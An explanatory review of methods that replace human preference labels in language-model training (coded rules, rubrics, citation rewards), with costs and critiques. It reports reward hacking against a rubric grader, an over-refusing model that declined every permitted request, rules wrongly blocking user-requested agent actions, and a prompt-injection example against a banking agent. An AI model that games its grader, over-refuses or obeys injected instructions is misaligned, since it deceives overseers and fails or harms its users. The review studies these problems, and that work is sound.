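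CAPE also describes human disagreement, which it puts at 30 to 50 percent, as a permanent ceiling on preference training. InstructGPT's labellers disagreed slightly less than 30 percent of the time. More importantly, a model's error rate can be lower than the rate at which individuals disagree, because training can average out random mistakes. The DPO model in CAPE's experiments broke the rules in only 13.1 percent of its answers.

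### Models that Meta never announced

The results come from one author at the company promoting the method, which is a reason to look for outside confirmation. A stronger reason is the set of models the author lists for the experiments: Llama-4-8B-Instruct as the base model, Llama-4-70B as the open extractor, and verifiers built on 1-billion- and 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 4.

None of these models appears in Meta's announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025). It introduced Scout, with 109 billion parameters, and Maverick, with 400 billion, and previewed Behemoth, with nearly two trillion. A later independent listing, *Llama 4*, includes the same three models and reports that Meta abandoned Behemoth before releasing it.

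The sizes match models from Meta's earlier Llama 3 family, so the version number may be a mistake. If so, nobody could repeat the experiment from the description, though the results wouldn't be false for that reason. It is also unclear which model produced the base violation rate that all the others start from.

If all 20,000 citation training examples for the human baseline received five judgments at $5 to $15 each, the labels for that one result would have cost $500,000 to $1.5 million. Labelling the training data for all three coded-rule tasks the same way would have cost $1.6 million to $4.8 million. That would be an unusually large expense for a single-author paper, and the cost of the labels matters to the paper's main argument.

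The author has released the rules, the rule language and the training settings, so other researchers can inspect them. The author has not made the trained models available, citing hosting constraints, although many organisations host models of 8 billion parameters. The author also withheld the full training data because it contains proprietary medical data, and offers synthetic versions instead.

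### The closest independent test

No independent replication of CAPE seems to have appeared by October 2026. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (Yu, 2026), from a different company, Corners, comes closest. It tests a related idea on AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as email or a bank account, and does not cover citations.

The danger here is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read. For example, an attacker might use a web page to instruct a banking assistant to send money to a stranger. Yu wrote a one-page security policy for each type of task, and software turned each policy into coded rules that could block forbidden actions. Such blocks usually only stop the agent, but Yu also used them as training labels.

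The agent, built on Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, attempted each training task several times. Runs that completed the task without breaking a rule became the preferred answers for DPO. Yu then compared ways of choosing the rejected answers.

| Rejected runs used in DPO | Share that broke a rule | Violating runs after training |
|---|---|---|
| None, before any training | Not applicable | 37.2% |
| Failed runs with no violation | 0% | 31.9% |
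| Any failed runs | 55% | 20.2% |
| Runs that broke a rule | 100% | 10.3% |

The more violations the rejected runs contained, the fewer the trained agent committed. The preferred runs and the training method stayed the same, so this is good evidence that the rules' verdicts were useful in themselves. The last set was the largest, at 113 pairs, but it kept its advantage when cut to 73, the number in the violation-free set.

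The measure of violations is circular in the same way as CAPE's, because the same rules supplied the labels and were used to score the test. But Yu also used the benchmark's own record of whether attacks had succeeded, which played no part in training with the rules. Successful attacks fell from 12.4 to 0.5 percent. On a group of tasks with its own rules, none of which the agent had seen in training, violations fell from 34.8 to 16.7 percent.

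These results support using automatic verdicts as preference labels, which seems to be the most important part of CAPE. They provide little evidence about CAPE's full loop, because Yu didn't correct any failed runs. Fine-tuning only on successful runs that passed the rules left violations at 28.8 percent, barely below the 30.8 percent from fine-tuning on all successful runs. Yu also didn't compare the automatic verdicts with human labels, so the experiment provides no independent check of CAPE's savings.

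The experiment also shows the harm that wrong rules can do. The rules would have blocked an action in 71 of the successful runs, including 26 in which the user had asked for that action. Three of the coded checks also differed from the written policy they were meant to enforce. In one training run, the success rate on travel tasks that required the agent to make a change, such as a booking, fell from 64.3 percent to zero. The average across all task types hid this drop because success rates on other tasks rose or stayed the same.

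If a developer uses a bad rule only to block actions, fixing the rule fixes the product immediately. But a model trained on the rule learns to avoid the action, so the developer also has to retrain it. The permitted cases therefore need as much human attention as the forbidden ones, and Yu concludes that the verdicts are most informative when training includes the same action in both permitted and forbidden cases.

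### What CAPE leaves to preference labels

Under CAPE, preference labels remain necessary for matters of taste, such as humour and creative writing, and for complicated situations where nobody can write adequate criteria. The paper also recommends them for new areas where people are still finding out what they require. A company developing a new skill will often be in that position, so it may need to review real answers with experts before it can write rules to replace labelling.

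The best overall result in the experiments used both methods.

| Training | Rule violations | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| DPO with human labels | 13.1% | 52.4% |
| CAPE | 2.5% | 56.1% |
| CAPE, then DPO with human labels | 2.9% | 63.7% |

Adding human labels after CAPE raised the win rate by 7.6 percentage points and violations by only 0.4 points. The CAPE paper suggests that DPO sometimes drops a required element to make an answer read better. That is probably a good trade for a chatbot, but a company with legal obligations might not accept it and could rerun the rules on finished answers as a safeguard.

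The low win rate for DPO alone is odd, because DPO, unlike CAPE, is meant to train the model to win such comparisons. This suggests the DPO baseline was weak, which would make CAPE's advantage look larger than it is.

Combining the methods also loses most of the saving. The items listed for both methods, with each training run counted once, total $68,000 to $178,000. With the corrected annotation cost, the total would be $268,000 to $778,000, nearly all of it for human labels.

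The cost might still fall with each additional skill. A company could buy general preference labels for tone and clarity once per model, and write separate rules for citations, approved drugs and refund policies. It would then pay for human judgment mainly when the model or the company's idea of good writing changed. CAPE's experiments don't test this, because each comparison trains a model once and never adds a skill later to see whether the earlier preference labels still work.

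## Rubrics: written criteria scored by a model

CAPE's coded rules can check whether an answer contains a citation, but not whether a refusal sounds judgmental. A language model can often detect that tone. OpenAI used one for this in 2024, in a method called Rule-Based Rewards, partly because human safety labels are expensive to replace each time the safety policy changes.

### Rule-Based Rewards at OpenAI

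*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes two problems with its human labels. Some annotators preferred answers about self-harm that gave a US suicide hotline number, which doesn't help people in other countries. The first model trained on the human safety labels refused every permitted request in the evaluation set, because too few of the labels ranked an unnecessary refusal low.

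For Rule-Based Rewards, the researchers began with a written policy that said which requests the model should answer, which it should refuse briefly, and which it should refuse with some empathy. They divided the policy into propositions, which are yes-or-no statements such as "the response contains a short apology" or "the response contains judgmental language". A language model, the grader, read each answer and gave the probability that each proposition was true. These probabilities adjusted the score from an ordinary reward model that OpenAI had trained on human labels for helpfulness:

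total reward = reward model's score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + ...

Each φ is one of the grader's probabilities, and each w is its weight. Suppose the reward model gives a polite refusal 0.5 and a judgmental one 0.7. The grader puts the probability of judgmental language at 0.02 for the first and 0.90 for the second. With a weight of −1.5 on that proposition, the totals become 0.47 and −0.65, so the polite refusal now scores higher.

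To fit the weights, the researchers had a model write four answers to each prompt. For a request that called for a refusal, these were a perfect refusal, two flawed ones and an answer with the forbidden content. The policy already determined their order, so nobody had to compare them. A program then adjusted the weights until better answers scored at least 1 point higher than worse ones where possible. This took a couple of minutes on a laptop.

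The researchers still had to label 518 answers by hand to check the grader and improve its instructions. The largest grader judged 93.6 percent of propositions correctly, and the smallest 43.8 percent. For the human-feedback baseline, annotators rated four answers to each of about 6,700 prompts, or roughly 26,800 answers. The rule-based method therefore used about 2 percent as many human-labelled answers, not counting the helpfulness labels that both methods used.

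Members of the research team evaluated the finished models without knowing which was which.

| Safety training | Answers with no disallowed content | Permitted requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, helpfulness labels only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human safety labels | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule-Based Rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The F1 score combines the two percentages and favours a balance between them. The model trained with rules had the best F1 score, while the model trained on human labels scored worse than the one with no safety training. But the model trained on human labels was the safest. Meta's Llama Guard 2 classifier flagged 1.2 percent of its answers to 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, compared with 4.8 percent for the model trained with rules. A developer concerned mainly with harmful content might have preferred the human labels.

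The test most relevant to recurring costs used a reward model trained on outdated safety labels, which made the language model refuse too much. Adding the rules made the language model safer and reduced unnecessary refusals by 10 percent, without anyone relabelling the old data. A new policy would still need new propositions, and someone would have to check that the grader applied them correctly.

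### A separate rubric for each prompt

OpenAI's propositions applied to every request of the same kind. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a different rubric for each medical or science prompt. They work at Scale AI, which sells human-labelled data and so has a commercial interest in which kinds developers want.

One of their medical prompts asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65-kilogram man with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The reference answer calculates a full correction of 780 milliequivalents (mEq) but recommends giving only about 150 at first, because correcting too fast is dangerous. The table scores two invented answers on four of the rubric's criteria, using the weights from the researchers' experiments. Answer A calculates the full dose and recommends giving all of it. Answer B recommends the smaller dose and explains why, but doesn't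 show the calculation.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculates the full requirement correctly | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Notes that the acidosis is severe | 0.3 | Yes | No |
| Score | 3.0 | 1.3 / 3.0 = 0.43 | 1.7 / 3.0 = 0.57 |

B scores higher, but A still gets a respectable score despite giving dangerous advice. Adding a criterion for avoiding overcorrection, with a weight of 0.9, would change A's score to 0.33 and B's to 0.67. Someone has to decide how much a dangerous mistake should lower a score, because a list of correct facts doesn't determine that.

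During training, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini graded them. The researchers tried both adding up the criteria as above and asking the grader for one score from 1 to 10 based on the whole rubric. The single score generally worked better. A fixed list of general criteria, such as "the response is concise", did worse because it missed what each question required.

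The next table comes from a test on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians.

| What the grader used during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| The prompt and answer only | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A model-written rubric, made without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A physician-written rubric | 34.8% |
| A model-written rubric, made from a reference answer | 35.9% |

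Rubrics helped, but giving the grader only a reference answer produced most of the same gain over an unaided one. The paper's headline improvements, up to 31 percent on HealthBench and 7 percent on a multiple-choice science test, are relative gains over an unaided grader and come from a separate set of runs.

None of these baselines is a reward model trained on preference labels, so the experiment doesn't show whether rubrics are better than the labels they might replace. The OpenAI study made that comparison, but only for safety.

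*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches at judging answers, but not at training a model. Three reward models trained on preferences picked the better answer in 47 to 50 percent of 1,147 pairs. Gemini 3 Pro, the best judge that wrote its own rubric, did so in 60 percent. It scored 57 percent without a rubric, so the stronger model accounts for most of the difference. The researchers also chose pairs in which features such as length or formatting could make the worse answer look better, and the three reward models date from 2024, before Skywork-Reward-V2.

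### What a comparison leaves out

A rubric can record how much better one answer is than another, while a plain preference label records only which is better. In *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) prove that the lack of this information can matter even with unlimited, perfectly accurate labels.

Suppose a model has three strategies for answering questions. It can't tell three types of question apart, so it has to use the same strategy for all of them. The numbers below show how useful each strategy would be.

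| Strategy | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 10 | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| Careful | 9 | 9 | 8 | 26 |
| Unusual | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The careful strategy is best overall but never comes first. If each strategy gets two points for first place and one for second, the quick one wins with four points to the careful one's three. Earlier research found that standard RLHF is equivalent to this voting rule, known as the Borda count.

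Now suppose the careful strategy is worth only 1 on each question. Its total falls from 26 to 3, but every comparison comes out the same as before. Telling the two cases apart could take only a few scores, but it can't be done with more preference labels.

For any pre-trained model and any way of learning from comparisons, there is some goal on which training falls far short of the best result available. The shortfall, measured as a ratio, grows at least in proportion to the square root of the number of strategies, so four times as many strategies would double the lower bound on the shortfall.

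The proof assumes that post-training teaches a model only when to use strategies it learned in pre-training, and that the model can't recognise the ideal strategy for every question. The result describes the worst case, so it doesn't show how much developers usually lose.

Disagreements among real annotators may supply some of the missing information. If 95 percent prefer one answer, the difference between the answers is probably larger than if 55 percent do, and the Bradley-Terry formula uses this to estimate scores. Zhao and colleagues accept that this can work if the formula correctly describes how people disagree, but point out that developers can't verify whether it does. They also prove that the problem remains under a different version of the formula.

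They think it could matter most for reasoning, where checking work is useful overall but makes many answers longer. On 50 reasoning questions, Gemini 2.0 Pro usually preferred a direct correct answer to an equally correct one that backtracked. The model stood in for human annotators, so this result is only suggestive.

A small number of scores removes most of the theoretical loss. A person could supply them instead of a rubric, by flagging terrible answers or marking how strong a preference is, as HelpSteer's annotators did. The scores also have to reflect what the answers are worth, and the gap of 0.14 between safe and dangerous advice in the bicarbonate example is probably much too small.

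### Who writes the rubrics and what they cost

OpenAI's researchers wrote one set of rules for each type of response. A rubric for each prompt is more precise, but the cost of writing rubrics then grows with the size of the dataset.

*Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026) reports that twenty clinicians spent 919 hours producing 3,108 accepted rubrics, an average of 17.7 minutes each. At $100 an hour, that is about $29.50 per rubric. OpenAI's o3 model wrote rubrics for about two cents each.

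For legal rubrics, *LexRubric* (2026) paid each expert $44.10 to $73.50 per case to write a reference answer and a rubric. Several experts worked on each case, and the total was about $154,000 for 872 cases, or $177 per case. In *ProfBench* (2025), each task took an expert 10 to 20 hours, including writing the prompt and 15 to 60 criteria and marking the answers. *JudgmentBench* (2026) reports that lawyers recruited through a data vendor typically earn $100 to $150 an hour. At that rate, a *ProfBench* task would cost $1,000 to $3,000 before review.

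Model-written rubrics can be cheap even for large datasets. *RULER* (2026), which trains models to draw vector graphics, spent $2,013 on rubrics and ideal drawings for 30,737 prompts, or about 6.5 cents per prompt.

| Rubric writer | Work included | Cost per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* | Rubric | $29.50 |
| Legal experts, *LexRubric* | Rubric and reference answer | $177 |
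| OpenAI's o3, *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* | Rubric | $0.02 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, *RULER* | Rubric and ideal drawing | $0.066 |

Grading the answers can be cheap too. *Autorubric* (2026) reports spending about $12 on a small training run with rubrics averaging 7.44 criteria. The run's settings imply about 12,800 graded answers, or about a tenth of a cent each.

Suppose the company that wants its model to cite sources pays the clinicians' price for a rubric on each of its 5,000 prompts. The rubrics would cost $147,500, compared with $60,000 for one round of preference labels. But the company could reuse the rubrics on a new model's answers, as with coded rules. If the alternative were to buy a full set of labels for each new model, the rubrics would cost less in total by the third round. The same is true for its court rulings, where rubrics at $177 each would cost $885,000,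 compared with $375,000 a round for lawyers' preference labels.

This assumes the rubrics stay useful. A new model may make mistakes that the rubrics don't cover, and a new requirement may mean revising thousands of rubrics instead of one shared policy. *RubiCap* (2026), which trains models to describe images, wrote its rubrics only once because updating them throughout training to match the current model would have been far more expensive.

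### Can models write good rubrics?

In the HealthBench experiment, rubrics that a model wrote from reference answers worked about as well as the physicians' rubrics. The 1.1-point difference between them means little, because in another test a similar set of model-written rubrics scored 37.2 percent instead of 35.9. This suggests that a developer could pay experts for good answers and have a model turn them into criteria.

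Experts may not even need to write reference answers. Training on rubrics that GPT-4o wrote without seeing such answers produced a score of 34.2 percent, close to the 34.8 percent from physicians' rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues still conclude that expert guidance is crucial. Their evidence is stronger for o3-mini, whose rubrics produced a score more than three points higher when it had reference answers.

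Zhang and colleagues found a much larger advantage for human rubrics. They tested each judge with no rubric, with a rubric it wrote itself, and with one written by people who had seen only the prompt. The table shows how often four of the judges picked the better answer.

| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
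| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

One prompt asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year", without giving an interest rate. The human-written rubric required the answer to ask for the missing rate. The model-written rubric checked the arithmetic instead, so an answer that assumed 3 percent scored higher. Similarly, a chemistry question in the *Rubrics as Rewards* data asks about "immulcifiers", presumably a garbled form of "emulsifiers", and its model-written rubric requires an explanation of how immulcifiers work.

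Writing more criteria didn't solve this. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell slightly when it sampled 32 model-written rubrics instead of four. With only two human criteria per prompt, Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4 percent, well above its result with any number of criteria it wrote itself. The human rubrics weren't cheap, since each took two annotators and a senior reviewer.

The two studies probably disagree largely because they measured different things. HealthBench measured a model after training on thousands of ordinary prompts, where some bad rubrics may do little harm. RubricBench tested individual judgments on pairs chosen to be difficult. A developer may be able to use cheap rubrics for most prompts and pay experts for those with missing information or hidden risks.

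Other results from 2026 also support using models for at least part of the work. In *RubricArmor* (2026), training on model-written rubrics for 2,000 chatbot prompts improved three models on outside benchmarks, as judged by GPT-4.1. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), a model wrote rubrics for sections of scientific papers, and experts contributed only existing text. Model-written text initially scored higher than expert writing because the rubrics rewarded each section for covering the whole paper. After four rounds of automatic revision of the rubrics against examples of expert writing, the expert writing scored higher.

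### Higher scores without better answers

A model can also learn to satisfy the grader without improving, which researchers call reward hacking. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, also from Scale AI, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on medical and science rubrics, using either the weak GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the grader. A panel of three frontier models then checked the grader's decisions.

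Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at criteria that the grader had just begun to mark as satisfied. They counted a decision as wrong only if all three panel members rejected it.

| Grader | Wrong new credits, medicine | Wrong new credits, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

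With the weak grader, the training score kept rising after the panel's score had levelled off. The model's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain. Many grading errors came from criteria with several parts. In the bicarbonate example, a grader might give full credit for "150 mEq over four hours" to an answer that mentioned the dose but not the time.

*Rubrics as Rewards* also used GPT-4o-mini as the grader, both for training and for the main HealthBench comparison. Some of the HealthBench gains could therefore come from fitting GPT-4o-mini's scoring biases. The improvement on multiple-choice science questions is better evidence of real learning because those questions have fixed answers.

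A stronger grader did not solve the problem. In medicine, the panel preferred the model trained with the strong grader to the original on 85.8 percent of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4 percent when it judged without them. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness.

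The rubrics may be the cause. About 90 percent of their weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9 percent went to checking for errors or unwanted content. Longer answers had more chances to meet the criteria that rewarded inclusion, and they also contained more false claims. Mahmoud and colleagues present this as a correlation, because they didn't retrain the model with a different balance of criteria.

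The same model's HealthBench score rose throughout training. HealthBench also scores answers with rubrics, and about three-quarters of the rubrics' weight rewards including something, so it can miss the same faults. A developer who tests only with rubrics might not notice that the answers are getting worse.

These results come from one training run per setting, and the judges without rubrics were also models. The panel agreed with human experts on individual criteria roughly as well as experts agree with one another, but the study didn't measure which complete answers physicians preferred.

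Adding more criteria for errors might help, but models may not be good at writing them. Gunjal and colleagues found that removing the model-written criteria for common mistakes made no difference to the HealthBench score. They suggest that anticipating a model's worst mistakes often takes human expertise. A developer could save money by having a model list what an answer should include. It could then pay experts to add what the answer must avoid and to compare some finished answers without the rubric.

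## Rewards for citing that need no human labels

A rubric can include a check for whether a source supports a claim, but a person or model then has to read the source. CAPE's coded rules checked only that a citation was present. Three methods from 2025 and 2026 are designed to reward support itself without collecting new human labels. SelfCite compares how likely a model is to write a given sentence when it has the cited text and when it doesn't, and the other two use a second model to read the evidence.

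### SelfCite: taking the cited sentences away

*SelfCite* (Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a model a long document with numbered sentences. After each statement in its answer, the model lists the numbers of the sentences it relied on. If the statement depends on those sentences, deleting them from the document should make the model much less likely to write it. If they are enough to support the statement, the model should still be likely to write it when the rest of the document is deleted instead.

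Write r for the statement, C for the whole document and E for the cited sentences. The two tests are

drop = log p(r given C) − log p(r given C without E)

hold = log p(r given E) − log p(r given C)

When the two are added, log p(r given C) cancels, which leaves

reward = log p(r given E) − log p(r given C without E)

Suppose the document is an article about the Forth Bridge, and the model writes "The bridge opened in 1890" and cites sentence 12.

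| What the model sees | Probability of the statement |
|---|---|
| The whole article | 0.60 |
| The article without sentence 12 | 0.05 |
| Sentence 12 alone | 0.50 |

The drop is log(0.60/0.05), or 2.48, and the hold is log(0.50/0.60), or −0.18. Their sum, the reward, is 2.30, which is also log(0.50/0.05). If the model had cited a sentence about the bridge's length, deleting it would leave the probability at 0.60. With only that sentence as context, the probability might be 0.04, for a reward of −2.71. Whole sentences have far smaller probabilities in practice, but the reward depends only on the ratio between them.

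The reward is less informative when the model already learned the fact in training. If it would write 1890 with a probability of 0.45 without sentence 12, the correct citation earns only 0.11. The reward is also small when the article gives the date twice, because deleting one mention leaves the other.

The reward also measures which text led the model to write the statement, and that text may not support it. A model might misread a sentence saying that construction of a bridge began in 1882 and write that the bridge opened that year. Citing the misread sentence would still earn a high reward. Chuang and colleagues want citations to point to the text the model used, and a reader who checked this citation would at least find the mistake.

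### Training on the model's own corrections

For each statement, the model writes ten candidate lists of sentences, about five of them distinct, and a program keeps the one with the highest reward. A developer can do this every time the model answers, but this requires more computing.

The researchers also used it to make training data. They took 2,000 questions about long documents and paired each of the model's answers with a copy that had the best-scoring citations but was otherwise identical. The copy was the preferred answer and the original was the rejected one. They then trained the model with SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no frozen copy of the model.

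OpenAI's GPT-4o scored the results on LongBench-Cite, a collection of five question-answering and summarisation tests. Recall measures how fully the cited text supports each statement, and precision measures whether each cited passage supports it. The table gives the average of the F1 scores, which combine recall and precision.

| System | Citation F1 |
|---|---|
| LongCite-8B, the starting model | 73.8 |
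| Best of ten candidates | 77.5 |
| After SimPO | 77.9 |
| After SimPO, then best of ten | 79.1 |
| Anthropic's Claude Citations | 81.3 |

The accuracy of the answers hardly changed, at 69.6 before SimPO and 69.8 after. That is a good result for 2,000 automatically made pairs.

However, LongCite-8B had already learned to cite from about 45,000 examples made with proprietary models. In a second experiment, the researchers did without those citations. They had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answer the same kind of questions and used ContextCite, an older deletion method, to identify which sentences had influenced each statement. Fine-tuning on about 11,000 of these examples gave an F1 score of 65.7, and SelfCite raised it to 71.5, about two points below LongCite-8B. Answer accuracy fell from 71.7 to 64.6 during fine-tuning, probably because the data contained no ordinary instructions. Even this version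 started from a model that Meta had post-trained with human preference labels.

The wrong citations in the pairs also had to be ones the model would make itself. When the researchers instead created bad citations by shifting good ones a few sentences along, F1 on the HotpotQA test fell from 64.1 to 41.6. Developers buy on-policy preference labels for the same reason, but here new pairs required only computing time. Results kept improving over three rounds, each with 2,000 new questions.

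### Why SelfCite needs a limit on length

The reward does not favour short citations. In the Forth Bridge example, citing sentence 12 and ten of its neighbours might raise the probability given only the cited text to 0.55. If the probability without those sentences stayed at 0.05, the padded citation would raise the reward from 2.30 to 2.40.

The researchers therefore discarded candidates that cited more than 384 tokens, unless the cited text was a single sentence. When the rejected answer in a training pair cited fewer sentences than the preferred one, they added random nearby sentences to its citations to make the numbers equal. The next table shows the results on HotpotQA.

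| Training | Precision | F1 | Tokens per citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.9 | 64.1 | 83.5 |
| 2,000 pairs, lengths not balanced | 62.9 | 60.5 | 152.9 |
| 2,000 pairs, lengths balanced | 82.3 | 71.5 | 105.7 |
| 8,000 pairs | 75.3 | 64.4 | 195.2 |

Without balancing, the model learned to cite more text and performed worse than before. With four times as much data, the improvement almost disappeared and the citations became the longest of all. Chuang and colleagues think the model drifted too far from the stored answers because SimPO has no frozen copy of the model to limit the drift.

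Some of the improvement remains when citations are kept short. With the usual length limit, choosing the best of ten candidates raised F1 on HotpotQA from 64.1 to 68.8. With a limit of 256 tokens, F1 reached 66.4, and the citations were almost exactly as long as the starting model's.

### Quoting a page instead of drawing a box

In a scanned report or a PDF full of charts, a citation usually has to point to a region of a page. A reward can compare the region the model cites with one that somebody has already marked. *MCite-RL* (2026) makes this comparison twice, rewarding the model for keeping the marked region in view as it narrows its search and for matching that region precisely at the end.

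Marking image regions takes human work even when software helps. *Remember-R1* (2026), a paper on models losing track of an image during long reasoning, used marked regions for a similar reward. People adjusted inaccurate boxes, removed unsupported keywords, and discarded or redid ambiguous cases to produce a final dataset of 38,657 examples.

In *Evidence Attribution in Visual Document Understanding without Coordinates or Region Labels*, Liu, Zhang and Xiao (2026) of Aalto University describe a system that avoids region labels. A separate program first divides every page into blocks, such as paragraphs or tables. The model then answers the question and copies out quotes as evidence. A retrieval model matches each quote to the block it most resembles, and that block becomes the citation. The answering model can cite a chart by quoting its caption.

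During training, another model acts as the judge. It reads the question, the correct answer, the model's answer and images of the matched blocks. It gives marks from 0 to 5 for the correctness of the answer, the relevance of the blocks and how completely they cover the evidence:

reward = (correctness / 5) × (relevance + coverage) / 10

A fully correct answer with 4 for relevance and 3 for coverage receives a reward of 0.70. With the same evidence, a correctness mark of 2 reduces the reward to 0.28, and a mark of 0 reduces it to zero. The judge looks at the blocks, not the quotes, so a fluent quote that leads to the wrong block scores badly.

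Unlike GopherCite's program, the reward doesn't require exact quotation. After training, 20.6 percent of the quotes matched the text of a block exactly and 50.6 percent matched it closely. Some of the others ran across two blocks, which the check counts as a failure. The Aalto system also returns a block for every quote, even if the quote is invented.

The researchers trained Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model that reads text and images, with GRPO on 1,584 questions. They tested it on 719 questions from CiteVQA, a benchmark that marks the evidence for each answer. A citation counts as correct if it overlaps enough with a marked region.

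| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary evidence found | 39.9% | 51.3% |
| Citation precision | 37.6% | 26.5% |
| Citations per answer | 2.1 | 4.6 |
| Good answers with good evidence | 22.4% | 33.8% |

The model found more evidence largely because it cited more than twice as many blocks. When the researchers cut its citations back to the original number, it found only about 31 percent of the necessary evidence, less than before training. That test penalizes a model that has learned to spread its evidence over more citations, but it shows that the individual citations hadn't become more accurate.

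Some of the extra citations may be useful. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, which played no part in the training, scored the relevance of the evidence on the 597 questions where the trained model cited more. The average score rose from 52.3 to 60.1 out of 100. Liu and colleagues conclude that many of the extra blocks contain supporting material that the benchmark doesn't mark. That is plausible, but it relies on a model's scores, and a reader might still prefer two citations to five.

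Asking for quotes instead of coordinates helped much more than training did. Six open models found at most 8.1 percent of the evidence when asked for its coordinates, and between 25.9 and 46.9 percent when asked to quote it. The coordinate format can work well, since Gemini 3.1 Pro found 68.9 percent with it in the benchmark's own published results, but that figure covers the full set of questions and isn't directly comparable. The main comparison doesn't include a system trained on marked regions, so it can't be used to estimate how much accuracy a developer would give up by not buying those labels.

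### DR Tulu: criteria that change during training

A long research report can't be compared with a single correct answer, and the facts it should contain may emerge only from searching. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write such reports by searching the web and scientific papers. Each citation in a report points to a short passage from the search results.

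The model first imitated about 16,000 examples, mostly from GPT-5. The researchers then used reinforcement learning on about 9,000 questions, with rubrics that changed as the model learned. For most of the questions, a program searched for relevant documents and a language model wrote criteria based on them. This made the criteria more specific. Another model judged that 56 percent of them stated a particular fact the report should contain, compared with 22 percent of criteria written without a search.

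At each step of training, the model wrote eight reports on a question. GPT-4.1 read all eight, along with their search results, and wrote new criteria that separated the better reports from the worse ones. GPT-4.1 mini scored the reports. A program deleted any new criterion on which every report had the same score, then kept up to five with the widest spread of scores.

The new criteria could also penalise unwanted behaviour. In a small test on a single question, the model began to put irrelevant Python code in a research survey. GPT-4.1 wrote criteria against this, after which the code became less common. The researchers say that the same process can discourage copying passages word for word, which is an easy way to write claims that the cited source supports.

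Updating the rubrics improved the average result by up to two points over keeping the first set.

### How DR Tulu scores a citation

DR Tulu has a reward for citations that is separate from its rubrics. A model extracts the claims from a report and scores each one for support and relevance. Support is 1 if the cited passage fully supports the claim, 0.5 if it partly does and 0 if it doesn't. Relevance is either 1 or 0. A claim with no citation gets 1 for relevance, and its support score depends on whether it needed a citation.

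claim score = 2 × support × relevance / (support + relevance)

citation reward = 0.6 × average claim score + 0.4 × share of cited passages that exist

Here is how a short report on the Forth Bridge might score.

| Claim | Citation | Support | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It opened in 1890 | A passage that gives the date | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| It is 2,467 metres long and has three towers | A passage that gives only the length | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
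| It carries about 200 trains a day | None, but it needs one | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| It is therefore more than a century old | None, and it doesn't need one | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The average is 0.67 and both cited passages exist, so the reward is 0.6 × 0.67 + 0.4 × 1, or 0.80.

Researchers call the check on support an entailment check because it tests whether a claim follows from a passage. A specialised model would need labelled training examples, such as the FEVER claims that GopherCite's developers reused. DR Tulu instead prompts a general language model to do the check. This requires no new labels, but the model's mistakes make the reward wrong.

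Under this formula, a report still earns 0.4 when all the passages it cites exist but none of them supports its claims. A third, smaller reward is for including at least one citation, though the model soon earned the maximum for that.

It also partly addresses whether readers want a citation, since the judge decides which uncited claims need one. Models may not be good at this, since those that Ando and Harada tested often disagreed with people about which sentence should have a citation. The formula can penalize a missing citation, but it doesn't penalize an unnecessary one as long as the passage supports the claim.

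### Results, and what the citation reward added

The next table gives citation scores on a benchmark of 100 scientific questions, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge.

| System | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with the same search tools | 53.7 | 40.3 |
| DR Tulu after imitation | 65.3 | 51.6 |
| DR Tulu after reinforcement learning | 90.5 | 71.6 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 77.4 | 43.1 |
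| Ai2 ScholarQA with Claude Sonnet | 92.4 | 81.2 |

Reinforcement learning improved precision by about 25 points and recall by 20. The test used a different judge model from training, so the improvement is unlikely to come only from the training judge's quirks. But the test measures much the same things as the citation reward, and a model scores both. The comparison with OpenAI is less reliable because its system cites whole web pages, while DR Tulu cites short passages.

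It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the citation reward. Shao and colleagues switched it off after 650 training steps because it no longer seemed necessary and its many calls to the judge slowed training. They also compared training with and without the reward from that point to step 1,300. Across four benchmarks, the model averaged 61.2 without it and 60.6 with it. They conclude that most of the progress came from the rubrics.

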